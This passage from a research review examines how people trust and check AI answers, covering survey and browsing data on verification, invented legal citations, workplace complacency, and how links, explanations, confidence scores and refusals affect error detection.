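
Access to the chatbot made people overconfident. Those who had it were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those who worked alone, and their confidence did not reliably fall as they received more wrong answers. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people do not adjust to an unreliable adviser without feedback. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* also found that people with AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong.

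In the third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each puzzle they solved, and told them after each one whether they had got it right. Among those who opened the chat, the share who followed a wrong AI answer fell from 80% to 58%, while the share who followed a right one rose from 88% to 92%. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious.

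It is unclear how much of this came from feedback, because the same people were also paid. The payments and feedback also raised accuracy on puzzles done without the chatbot, from 42% to 64%, so participants may have rejected more wrong answers because they solved the puzzles themselves. People can't use reasoning alone to work out a fact such as the year a museum opened.

### When people trust AI too little

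Older research found the opposite problem. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithm is the better choice. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described "algorithm appreciation," a preference for an algorithm's judgment over a person's.

Studies find that people are, on average, mildly averse to AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers responded to AI less favorably by 0.21 standard deviations. If we picked one person's response to AI and another's to the alternative at random, the response to AI would be less favorable about 56% of the time. The researchers argue that the aversion depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and often results from how studies are designed.

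Aversion to AI should be weak in search. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), an analysis of more than 160 studies, suggests that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task does not need to be tailored to them. MIT Sloan gives the example of predicting a product's sales. Looking up a date or a rule also meets both conditions, but asking about one's own symptoms may not.

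In the largest experiment on AI search, people reported slightly less trust in a text, on average, when they believed AI had written it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults results for nine queries on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Everyone saw the same text for a given query, but some were told that it came from AI and others that it came from a traditional search. The result is fragile, because the drop in trust was clear for only one of the nine subjects, inflation, and in one of the researchers' checks the overall effect was the only one whose significance changed.

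People who often used AI search trusted it more. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 934 people. Neither result shows that people learn from experience how much to trust AI, because people who already trust it are also more likely to use it. In the American experiment, those who trusted the AI results more spent less time on them. Adding links increased trust even when the links were broken or invented.

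Li and Aral measured trust, while Jones and colleagues measured reliance, so their results do not conflict. People seem to undervalue AI when they think they already know the answer, and to accept its answers too readily when they do not, which is the case in most searches. Participants in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, for example, relied too little on GPT-4o and were overconfident in their own judgments.

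### Why searching teaches people so little

Some wrong answers are easy to discover. Google's AI features sometimes recommended a disconnected helpline, and anyone who called it found out at once. But someone who reads in an AI Overview that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 will probably never discover that the correct year is 1986, because nothing they do depends on it.

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback can also come late or be hard to interpret. The effects of bad advice about diet or savings may take years to appear. A person who follows a chatbot's advice on a job application and is rejected cannot tell whether the advice caused the rejection, since stronger candidates may have applied. Some historical and political questions never get a decisive answer.

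If people assume that an answer is right until they learn otherwise, the error rate they see is

apparent error rate = *e* × *r*

where *e* is the tool's real error rate and *r* is the share of its errors that they discover. Suppose that *r* is one in five. A tool that gives false answers 30% of the time then appears to be wrong only 6% of the time. In the earlier worked example, checking saved time only if the error rate was above 10.4%, so this tool's user should check every answer but would see no reason to.

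People can also underestimate how reliable an AI tool is. Someone who checks only the answers that look odd, or who mostly hears about AI from news stories about absurd mistakes, sees a much higher share of wrong answers than the tool usually gives. That person may give up a tool that would have served them better than the alternative, as research on algorithm aversion describes.

Even accurate feedback can mislead people if they apply it to the wrong kind of question. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan on how people infer what a language model can do. We may assume that a friend who is fussy about grammar also writes good sentences, and people make similar guesses about language models. If a tool were right on 95% of settled facts and 45% of the day's news, a user who had tested it on capital cities and birth dates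 would have good reason to trust it on settled facts, but might wrongly trust it on news too.

People learn whether a tool's answers are right mainly by checking them, since their searches don't otherwise provide that feedback. Someone who stops checking because a tool seems reliable loses the best way to find out that it isn't, or that it has become worse since they last checked.

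## How often do people check AI answers in daily life?

People open the sources of AI answers far less often than they say they do. In the best available browsing records, Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of the pages that had a summary. In a six-country survey, a third of people said they always or often click such links. But clicks are a poor measure of checking, and no study appears to have recorded how often people act on a wrong answer they would have caught by checking.

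### What people say about trust

Surveys give very different figures for how many people trust AI answers, largely because they ask different questions. In its foreword, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) cites separate BBC research which found that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

Other surveys suggest more caution. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* covers 5,153 US adults surveyed in August 2025. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers about 2,000 people in each of six countries, and the institute's *Digital News Report 2026* covers nearly 100,000 people in 48 markets. The 2026 report's figures on trust appear in articles by Tobitt (2026) for the trade magazine Press Gazette, in *‘Unsettled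 Time’* (2026) from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, and in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Share who trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, 2025 | UK adults | AI's ability to summarize information accurately | Just over a third "completely" |
| Pew, August 2025 | US adults who had seen AI summaries | Information in the summaries | 6% "a lot," 53% at least some |
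| Reuters Institute, June–July 2025 | People in six countries who had seen AI search answers | Those answers | 50% |
| *Digital News Report*, January–February 2026 | Adults in 48 markets | News in chatbot answers | 20% (6% in the UK) |
| *Digital News Report*, January–February 2026 | People who use chatbots for news | News in chatbot answers | 44% |

The British are not unusually trusting. The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey generally found that more people trusted ChatGPT than distrusted it, but the UK was the exception. The BBC's high figure is therefore probably due in large part to the question it asked. People may think summarizing information is easier than reporting the news, and they may say they "completely trust" a tool even if they sometimes doubt it.

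Trust figures also depend on whether a survey includes people who don't use the tools. In the *Digital News Report*, 20% of people trust news from chatbots, and about 10% get news from them each week. If the 44% trust figure for users describes this group, only about 17% of everyone else trusts such news. Search Engine Journal reports a 2026 YouGov poll in which 28% of Americans trusted AI search. Pew's figure was 53%, but it covers only people who had seen AI summaries and includes those with just "some" trust.

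These figures don't show whether people trust AI too much, since some trust is reasonable in a tool that is right nine times out of ten. It matters more whether people are warier when a mistake would have serious consequences. Many people in the Reuters Institute's survey said they are, and described checking answers about health or politics against other sources.

### What browsing records show

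Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examined what people did after a Google search, using data from 900 American adults who let an app record their browsing throughout March 2025. The researchers later reran the searches to see which ones produced an AI summary, and 12,593 of 68,879 (18%) did.

| Next action | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
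| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

About 520 of the participants made at least one search that produced a summary, and they averaged roughly 24 such searches each during the month. At a rate of 1%, a typical person would open a summary's source about once every four months.

Three problems with Pew's method could make the true rate a little higher or lower than 1%, but they are very unlikely to have hidden a rate of 20%. Pew collected at most three links from each summary, so it missed clicks on any others. But if a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted any click on it toward the summary. Pew also reran the searches one to six weeks later, when Google may have shown a different summary or none.

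The difference between pages with and without summaries is harder to interpret, because people were searching for different things. Google produced a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop usually wants to open its website, so short searches would probably lead to more clicks even without AI summaries.

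Pew appears not to have repeated the study, so these figures describe Google as it was in March 2025. They also don't cover chatbots, whose users may behave differently.

In surveys, people report clicking on sources much more often than Pew recorded. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 33% of those who had seen AI answers said they always or often click the links, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. Even if "often" meant only one answer in four, the first group alone would click on a source after about 8% of all answers, eight times the rate Pew recorded. According to GIJN, the *Digital News Report* found that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the sources.

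Tobitt (2025), in *Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview*, describes a poll of 1,000 Americans for a marketing agency, in which 13.3% said they click on a website every time they read an AI Overview. If these respondents search as much as everyone else, their clicks alone would produce a higher click rate than Pew found among all its participants, even counting clicks on ordinary results.

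Some of the gap may come from summaries that people never read. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 60% said they read AI summaries, 30% said they don't, and 10% weren't sure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). But even if Pew's participants had read only half of the summaries they were shown, counting only those would raise the click rate from 1% to just 2%. People probably also remember the searches that mattered to them, which they are most likely to have checked, and some may say they check because it sounds responsible.

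### What a missing click can mean

People may have good reasons for not opening a source. A wrong answer about an actor's age, for example, does no harm, so checking it isn't worth the time. Some people may half-remember the answer and only want to confirm it. Others may see the same answer in the ordinary results below the summary, so they have compared several sources without clicking on any of them.

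People can also check by searching again. In a survey described in a press release, National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, 72% of AI users said they turn to Google to check an AI answer, while 46% said they look at the sources the tool provides. A second Google search would appear in Pew's data as a page visit without a click.

People clicked on a result on only 15% of pages without a summary, compared with 9% of pages with one. We should expect fewer clicks even if every summary were correct. With ordinary links, people often have to open a page to get the answer, but a summary already gives them one, so opening the source is an extra step.

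The 1% figure limits how much checking could have happened through the summary's own links. Suppose that 5% of the summaries were wrong. Even if people had clicked those links only when the summary was wrong, they would have done so for at most one in five wrong summaries. Clicks on ordinary results could have caught the rest, but only if people had been remarkably good at choosing when to click. To find out how many errors people accepted, researchers would need to grade the summaries in a browsing study and ask people afterward what they believed.

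### The claim that only 8% of people check

According to a widely repeated statistic, only 8% of people verify AI answers. *92% of People Don't Verify AI Answers* (2026), an anonymous blog post from AI Reliance Test, turns this into the claim that 92% of AI users never check what they receive, and attributes it to an unnamed 2025 report.

The 92% figure appears to come from *The AI Trust Gap* (Martin, 2025), a survey by the marketing site Exploding Topics. In it, 7.71% of respondents said they *always* follow the links in AI Overviews, another 11% said they usually do, and roughly 40% fell between "usually" and "rarely." The 92% who did not answer "always" therefore include many people who check sometimes or most of the time. The question also covered only links in AI Overviews, so someone who always checked answers by searching again could have answered "never."

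The survey is weak evidence even on the questions it covered. It included only people who said they had noticed an increase in AI-generated content, and the company that owns the site sells tools for getting brands mentioned in AI answers. Of the 8% who said they always follow the links, about 80 people, 63% said they always trust AI Overviews, compared with 2% of those who never follow the links. Checking may have reassured them, they may click out of interest rather than doubt, or some may have chosen "always" for every question.

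In the National Law Review survey, which covered verifying in general, 17% of AI users said they always verify and only about 12% said they rarely or never do. This is another marketing-style survey and no more reliable, but it shows how much the results depend on the wording of the question. There is no good reason to use the 8% figure.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file and can find out within minutes whether a case exists, but many still cite cases that AI invented. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI made up. It listed 2,184 decisions on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026).

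A case generally qualifies only if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that somebody relied on invented content. An accusation by the other side is not enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions. Most entries involve citations of cases that don't exist. Others involve real cases that the filing quotes falsely or misrepresents. People send in many of the examples, so the list can't be complete, as *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) points out. That may be one reason American cases make up more than two-thirds of it.

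Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held 712 cases in late December 2025. About 90% of the decisions were written that year, which is fewer than two a day. By early May 2026 the database held 1,398 cases. It grew by about five cases a day from December to May and again from May to October, so growth was fast but no longer speeding up. Some of the additions may be older decisions that contributors found late.

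Of the database's 50 newest entries in early May 2026, 28 concerned people representing themselves and 18 concerned lawyers. Most of the others involved judges, a prosecutor or an arbitrator. The database lists both the prosecutor and the judge in *Payne v. The State*, a murder case in Georgia, as having used AI.

The state's Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

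Lawyers still need to check answers from tools made for them. Two of the 50 entries name LexisNexis products and one names CoCounsel, all sold for legal research. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The library also mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem persisted despite earlier court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

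The cases prove that a duty to check, an easy check and the threat of a fine are sometimes not enough. They can't show how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody counts the invented citations that lawyers catch before they file. The number of cases in the database depends on five things:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with invented material × share the filer misses × share a court notices and discusses × share that reaches the database

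The growth of the database is not evidence that people check less than they used to. If three times as many people used AI to write filings and nothing else changed, including how carefully they checked, the number of recorded cases would triple. Judges have also become more alert to the problem, which would raise the count too.

### Invented quotations

Writers who specialize in AI have made the same mistake. Axios reports that in 2026 The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. Earlier that year, Benj Edwards, a reporter who covers AI, lost his job for publishing a story about a rogue AI agent with quotations that an AI had made up. Evidently, even people who know that these tools invent things don't always check.

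Invented quotations are unusually likely to be discovered, because the people quoted know what they said. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) describes a European journalist who apologized for using AI-fabricated quotations, including one from the article's own author. A Dutch freelancer had become suspicious of the piece and contacted the people it discussed. Nobody is similarly placed to object to a wrong date or statistic, so it can stay in print much longer. As with court filings, there is no count of the quotations that writers checked and removed, and three well-known cases don't show how common the problem is.

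### Checking at work

In most work, there is no judge or misquoted source to expose an error. The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* reports that a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries found complacent reliance on AI was common. Telangana Today's reprint of the article gives the share who rely on AI output at work without verifying it as 66%. Like the 8% figure, this is a share of people, not of answers, so it could include someone who skipped only one check all year.

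In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) ran six experiments with 1,370 people to find out why workers skip checks. In the first, participants played marketing staff who had to approve or reject four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. One post wrongly claimed that the shop was open around the clock, and another offered free shipping on every order, when it applied only to orders over $50. Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that a basic check was enough and that the posts could go straight to the client.

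People who felt less accountable for checking scored higher on a measure of complacency. Each extra point of complacency raised the odds of accepting a false post by about 75% for one post and 60% for the other, but made no clear difference to the odds of accepting the true posts. A second experiment with 160 retail workers gave similar results. Le and Kunz conclude that workers neglect checks when they don't expect to be held accountable for them, which is more specific than Axios' summary of the paper.

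The evidence for calling this the "primary driver" is limited. In the first three experiments, felt accountability explained no more than about 15% of the differences in complacency. The analysis also used how accountable people said they felt, not which instructions they had received, so some other trait might explain both their ratings and their complacency. In the first experiment, the instructions raised average accountability ratings only from 5.6 to 6.1. Given the estimated effect through complacency, an increase of that size would change the odds of accepting a false post by only about 7%. In the third experiment, where the instructions affected felt accountability much more, the same calculation gives about 30%.

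Workload also mattered in a later experiment about a refund request, where feeling less accountable was clearly linked to complacency only when participants had both a complicated procedure and several other urgent tasks. Accountability cannot be the whole explanation, because some lawyers don't check their citations even though they have to answer to a judge for every one.

Complacency in these experiments differed from high trust. Le and Kunz measured overreliance, the belief that the AI knows better, separately from complacency and found no clear link between overreliance and accountability. Workers can skip a check without trusting the tool, so trust surveys are a poor guide to how often people check.

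When one person doesn't check an AI answer, someone else may have to. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, about 19%, described AI shifting work to the recipient, who had to verify claims, cut unnecessary text or redo the task. Fourteen complained about colleagues who sent unreviewed AI text with a request to verify it, and one compared this to "subcontracting the work." These complaints come from people who noticed the problem, so they don't show how much unchecked text passed without comment. Checking may also be harder for the recipient than for the sender, because a pasted answer often arrives without its links or the original question.

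## How do people spot a dubious answer, and what helps them?

People mostly catch a false answer when it contradicts itself or something they already know, and many false answers do neither. In experiments, people caught more errors when they had links or passages from the sources, and far fewer when they read an AI's explanation of why the answer was right. Arguing with the tool is a poor test because it may repeat a wrong answer or change a right one.

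### What people notice without help

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports how 192 people, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, responded to open-ended questions about ChatGPT's false answers. Of the 187 who used tools like ChatGPT, 68% remembered a hallucination, 18% said they had never encountered one, and 14% weren't sure. Among those who remembered one, 58% said they had noticed it because of poor content, such as an inconsistent or plainly wrong answer. Another 5% mentioned intuition or common sense.

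Surveys like this one capture only the errors that people noticed, so they make obvious errors seem more typical than they are. Two participants lost trust only when they saw the questionnaire's example of a hallucination, and one of them had already used ChatGPT to summarize many texts.

About half of the participants said they checked answers selectively. One checked only when an answer seemed wrong or unclear, and so would miss any error that looked right. Another checked more when a mistake would do more harm, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed less logical. This second approach is better because the first two reasons apply even when an answer looks right.

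Americans give similar reasons for double-checking AI answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 people who used AI at least monthly. About 59% said they double-checked to be sure for themselves, 52% before passing information on, and 39% because the subject was important. They mostly searched online or looked at the tool's sources. Few compared several chatbots or asked a chatbot how confident it was.

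*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 10,536 messages from a year of ChatGPT conversations by 36 American students. The students rarely expressed doubt openly. The words "are you sure" appeared in six messages, and only 7 of the 36 students showed what the paper calls trust calibration. These students often kept the structure of an answer but questioned its details.

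Students who corrected ChatGPT usually had something to compare its answer with. One noticed that it had left density out of a chemical-engineering derivation and gave it the correct equation. Students who asked for code could run it to see whether it worked. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar subject can't check the answer in either of these ways.

Another student wanted recent fiction for young adults. ChatGPT recommended *Floodlight* by Anna Godbersen, a book that does not exist, and gave a detailed plot and a publication date of January 2022. ChatGPT had also given September 2021 as its knowledge cutoff, so the date should have raised suspicion. The student asked where to find the book, and ChatGPT suggested trying bookstores or libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and left.

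Ammari and colleagues interpret quiet exits like this one as a loss of trust, but the student may have left to look for the book. The logs don't show why the student left, or whether students checked answers in a textbook or another browser tab. The students were also using an old version of ChatGPT, so the logs provide little evidence of how people treat answers with links.

### Which warning signs track accuracy

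A warning sign is useful if wrong answers show it more often than right ones do. In terms of odds,

odds of error after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of wrong answers with the sign / share of right answers with it)

Length and fluency are poor signs that an answer is correct. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised only people's confidence. The presence of citations is not much better, since the health overviews that Agnoli and colleagues tested were about as accurate without citations as with them.

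An internal contradiction is a much stronger sign that an answer is wrong. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT explain both the right and the wrong answer to each of 12 factual questions. Three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of those for right answers did. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The wrong answer was yes, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half.

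Twelve right answers are too few to show that right answers never contain contradictions. Kim and colleagues had also told ChatGPT which answer to defend, and this may produce more contradictions than ordinary mistakes do. But suppose that a quarter of wrong answers do contradict themselves, that no right ones do, and that a tool is wrong 10% of the time. The chance that an answer without a contradiction is wrong is then

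(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

A contradiction would be nearly decisive, but its absence lowers the chance of error only from 10% to 7.7%.

Readers have good reason to check an answer that conflicts with what they already know, but not to reject it outright. People in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were often wrong even when they felt almost certain. However, the questions were unusually hard, and confidence is probably a better guide in everyday matters.

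A dead link removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. The page may have moved, or the model may have invented the address but got the fact right. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, participants sensibly became less confident when links failed to open or led to irrelevant pages.

Suspiciously exact figures are harder to judge, because true answers contain exact figures too. Irons and colleagues wrote a true and a false summary of a study on feeding predators to protect the capercaillie, a large grouse. In the true summary, the number of chicks per hen rose by 130%, and in the false one, breeding success rose by 35%. The pair shows that a false figure can look as exact as a true one, but not how common such errors are, because the researchers deliberately matched the summaries in detail. Exact figures are at least easy to check, because a reader can look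 for them on the cited page.

### Links and explanations

Kim and colleagues used their 12 questions in an experiment with 308 Americans. Each person answered eight of them with help from "Theta," a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both, or neither. Participants did not learn how accurate Theta was or whether their own answers were right. The table shows how often their final answers were correct.

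| What came with Theta's answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Links | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links helped in both cases. The figures for wrong answers are all low partly because the researchers picked questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot test, so Theta's false answers were often the ones people found more plausible.

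Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link, while 45 clicked at every opportunity. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. More careful people may have clicked more, so the links may have helped less than this suggests. People who opened a link also spent about a minute longer per question.

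Even among those who opened a link, 63% stayed with the wrong answer, although the researchers found that the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

The best combination of explanations and links depends on how accurate the tool is. If people behaved the same way with a tool that was right 90% of the time, they would be right on 74% of questions with explanations and links, 72% with explanations alone and 69% with links alone. They would still accept the fewest wrong answers with links alone. A company that wants its users to be right as often as possible would therefore add explanations, while one that wants to avoid rare but serious mistakes might leave them out.

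People accepted most wrong answers even when the explanation contradicted itself, as with the two population figures for Brazil and South America. They accepted 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictory explanations belonged to only three questions, which may also have been easier, so the contradictions may not explain all of the difference.

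### Passages from the source

Irons and colleagues ran an experiment comparing reading the evidence with reading an argument about it. They asked 162 people to judge 15 AI-written answers about three science articles; about 30% of the answers were false. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

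The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the published averages, with the formula used earlier for Dell'Acqua's recruiters.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| False answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
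| True answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The groups' overall accuracy differed so little that chance could explain it. But people who read explanations caught only about half as many false answers as those who read paragraphs. They also rejected very few true answers, which offset the false ones they missed, so overall accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

People who were given explanations trusted them about as much as the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. The groups differed in how much they trusted the answers, so asking only about trust in the explanations would have missed the difference.

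The explanations were unusually one-sided because the researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, although its explanations sometimes included objections to false answers anyway. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they had some reason to think the checking was already done. Explanations that gave arguments for and against an answer might do less harm.

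The type of help made no clear difference to accuracy for simple answers, such as where a study took place. For answers that summarized several parts of an article, people with the whole text did better than those with explanations. They also seemed to do better than those with paragraphs, but that gap may be due to chance. People with paragraphs may have rejected true answers because part of the evidence was elsewhere in the article.

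### Citations and trust

Citations can raise trust even when they have nothing to do with the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people saw random citations taken from other participants' questions.

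Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations raised trust more. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They could hover over a citation to see its web address, but did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%.

Glancing at a citation's web address seems to have been enough to remove the undeserved trust that random citations gave an answer. When people checked random citations, they rated the answer 7.6 on average, about the same as the 7.7 for answers with no citations. But people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to check, so checking may not have caused all of the drop in trust.

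Ding and colleagues did not record whether the answers were right, so their results can't show how many errors citations help people catch. Their results and the experiment by Kim and colleagues suggest that citations reassure nearly everyone but give protection against wrong answers mainly to the minority who look at them.

### Warnings and confidence scores

A permanent notice that AI can make mistakes can't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, because it appears beside both. To be useful, a warning has to appear more often beside wrong answers.

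Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested warnings of this kind in *Trust Me on This*. They showed people two answers to the same question, one that drew on relevant passages and one that covered a single aspect of the subject or came from the model's memory. People chose the answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing notes about both. For example, a note on a weak answer stated that nobody could trace the answer to a source.

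People preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. The increase is large, but the evidence is limited. Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 60% of the comparisons. Everyone saw the answers without notes first, so some may have changed their choices because they thought the researchers expected them to. The study measured which answer people trusted more, so it doesn't show whether they believed false statements.

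Unlike the explanations that Irons and colleagues tested, which supported the answer, these notes described its weaknesses. To write such a note, a tool has to detect that its sources don't support what it wrote, whereas the researchers in this study already knew which answers were weak.

Confidence scores are another kind of warning. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 Americans a chatbot's right or wrong answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with a label of high or low confidence, a confidence score of 85% or 30%, source icons, or nothing extra. The indicators slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. People were skeptical of the medical answers whatever the label.

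It makes sense that a label stops mattering once people know the truth. In an ordinary search nobody tells them the truth, so the label's small initial effect is the relevant one.

In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues also found that people disagreed about what a confidence score means. Some took a score of 85% as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked. Another said they would probably stop using AI if a high-confidence answer turned out to be wrong. But if a score of 85% accurately reflects the chance that an answer is right, about 15 of every 100 answers with that score will be wrong.

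Hedges in plain words can also help. Irons and colleagues cite an experiment in which first-person hedges lowered people's trust in an AI and made their own answers more accurate. Warren and colleagues add that people's reactions to hedges depend heavily on the wording.

Marking the doubtful parts of an answer has had mixed results. Warren and colleagues describe a study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect errors. Marks on the relationships stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, possibly because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

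### A tool that declines to answer

A tool can also refuse to answer when it lacks evidence. *Learning from AVA*, by Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026), describes AVA, a tool that uses more than 4,000 World Bank reports to answer questions. AVA links its claims to the exact page and highlights the passage. If the reports don't support an answer, it declines to give one, explains why and suggests what to try next.

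More than 2,200 people in 116 countries took part in a five-month trial, but the findings about trust come from interviews with only 20 of them. Seventeen gave the citations the highest rating for usefulness, and the other three gave the second highest. They checked claims that were surprising or contained numbers, and none reported finding a cited page that didn't support the claim.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often AVA's answers are wrong. People who check only surprising claims will miss errors that seem plausible. The researchers, some of whom work for the World Bank, also did not plant false claims to see who would notice. One interviewee was sure that AVA never makes things up, but nobody could know that from a few selective checks. Many interviewees already trusted the World Bank's reports, so page-level links might not win as much trust for a less respected collection.

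Users disagreed about the refusals. One researcher thought "I don't know" was half of the answer, because it pointed to a gap in the evidence. Another user threatened to go back to Google if the tool refused too often. A cautious tool protects people from false answers only as long as they don't switch to one that always answers.

### Looking elsewhere

Professional fact-checkers look up what others say about an unfamiliar website, a habit most readers lack. In a study from before AI answer tools existed, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 students evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the page, and professional-looking design often misled them. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to research the organization behind the site, and they reached better conclusions in less time.

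Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. Mike Caulfield, a digital-literacy expert, teaches it as part of a method called SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims, quotations and pictures to their original context.

Checking an AI answer is slightly different from checking a website, because the answer has no author whose reputation the reader can look up. The reader has to investigate the pages it cites instead. Tracing a claim to its origin is especially useful, because a model may accurately summarize a page that is wrong. For example, someone who only compared the hot-dog ranking with Thomas Germain's website would have found a perfect match.

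Lateral reading works less well in a data void. In the first hours of a hoax, other pages may all repeat it, and several copies of one story can look like independent confirmation. If a dramatic claim appears only on obscure sites, the lack of better coverage is a reason to doubt it.

It is unclear how much searching the web to check answers helps people who use AI answer tools. Kim and colleagues asked participants not to search the web themselves, so their experiment may underestimate how many errors a determined reader would catch.

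### Asking the tool to look again

Caulfield also recommends asking a chatbot follow-up questions, such as what evidence supports or contradicts a claim. He thinks a first answer is often poor only because the investigation stopped too early.

The smaller study by Kim and colleagues gives a rough test of this. They watched 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024 to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and in nine of those the person ended up agreeing with it. The participants then repeated the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or a step-by-step explanation, or telling ChatGPT it was wrong.

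In 44 of the 47 repeated tasks, people gave the same final answer as before. In the other three, they went from a wrong answer to the right one. Kim and colleagues conclude that the follow-ups did not make people more accurate. But only about 11 answers were wrong to begin with, so correcting three without making any others wrong is a better result than that conclusion suggests. The sample is too small to show whether follow-ups help, and in two of the three corrected cases ChatGPT itself gave a wrong answer the first time and a right one the second.

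Confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, although the answers hardly changed. One reason people gave was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer, which is weak evidence. Suppose that a tool is wrong 10% of the time, and that when asked again it repeats 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If the second answer matches the first, the chance that it is wrong is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6%

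If the second answer is different, the chance that the first was wrong rises to 31%. These numbers are invented, but whenever a tool tends to repeat its mistakes, users learn much more from a changed answer than from a repeated one.

The most useful follow-up gives the user something to check. In one study, participants had to work out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. One participant accepted its answer, but noticed the mistake after checking sources and then answered correctly. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure would not have given that person the board's size.

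### Arguing with the tool

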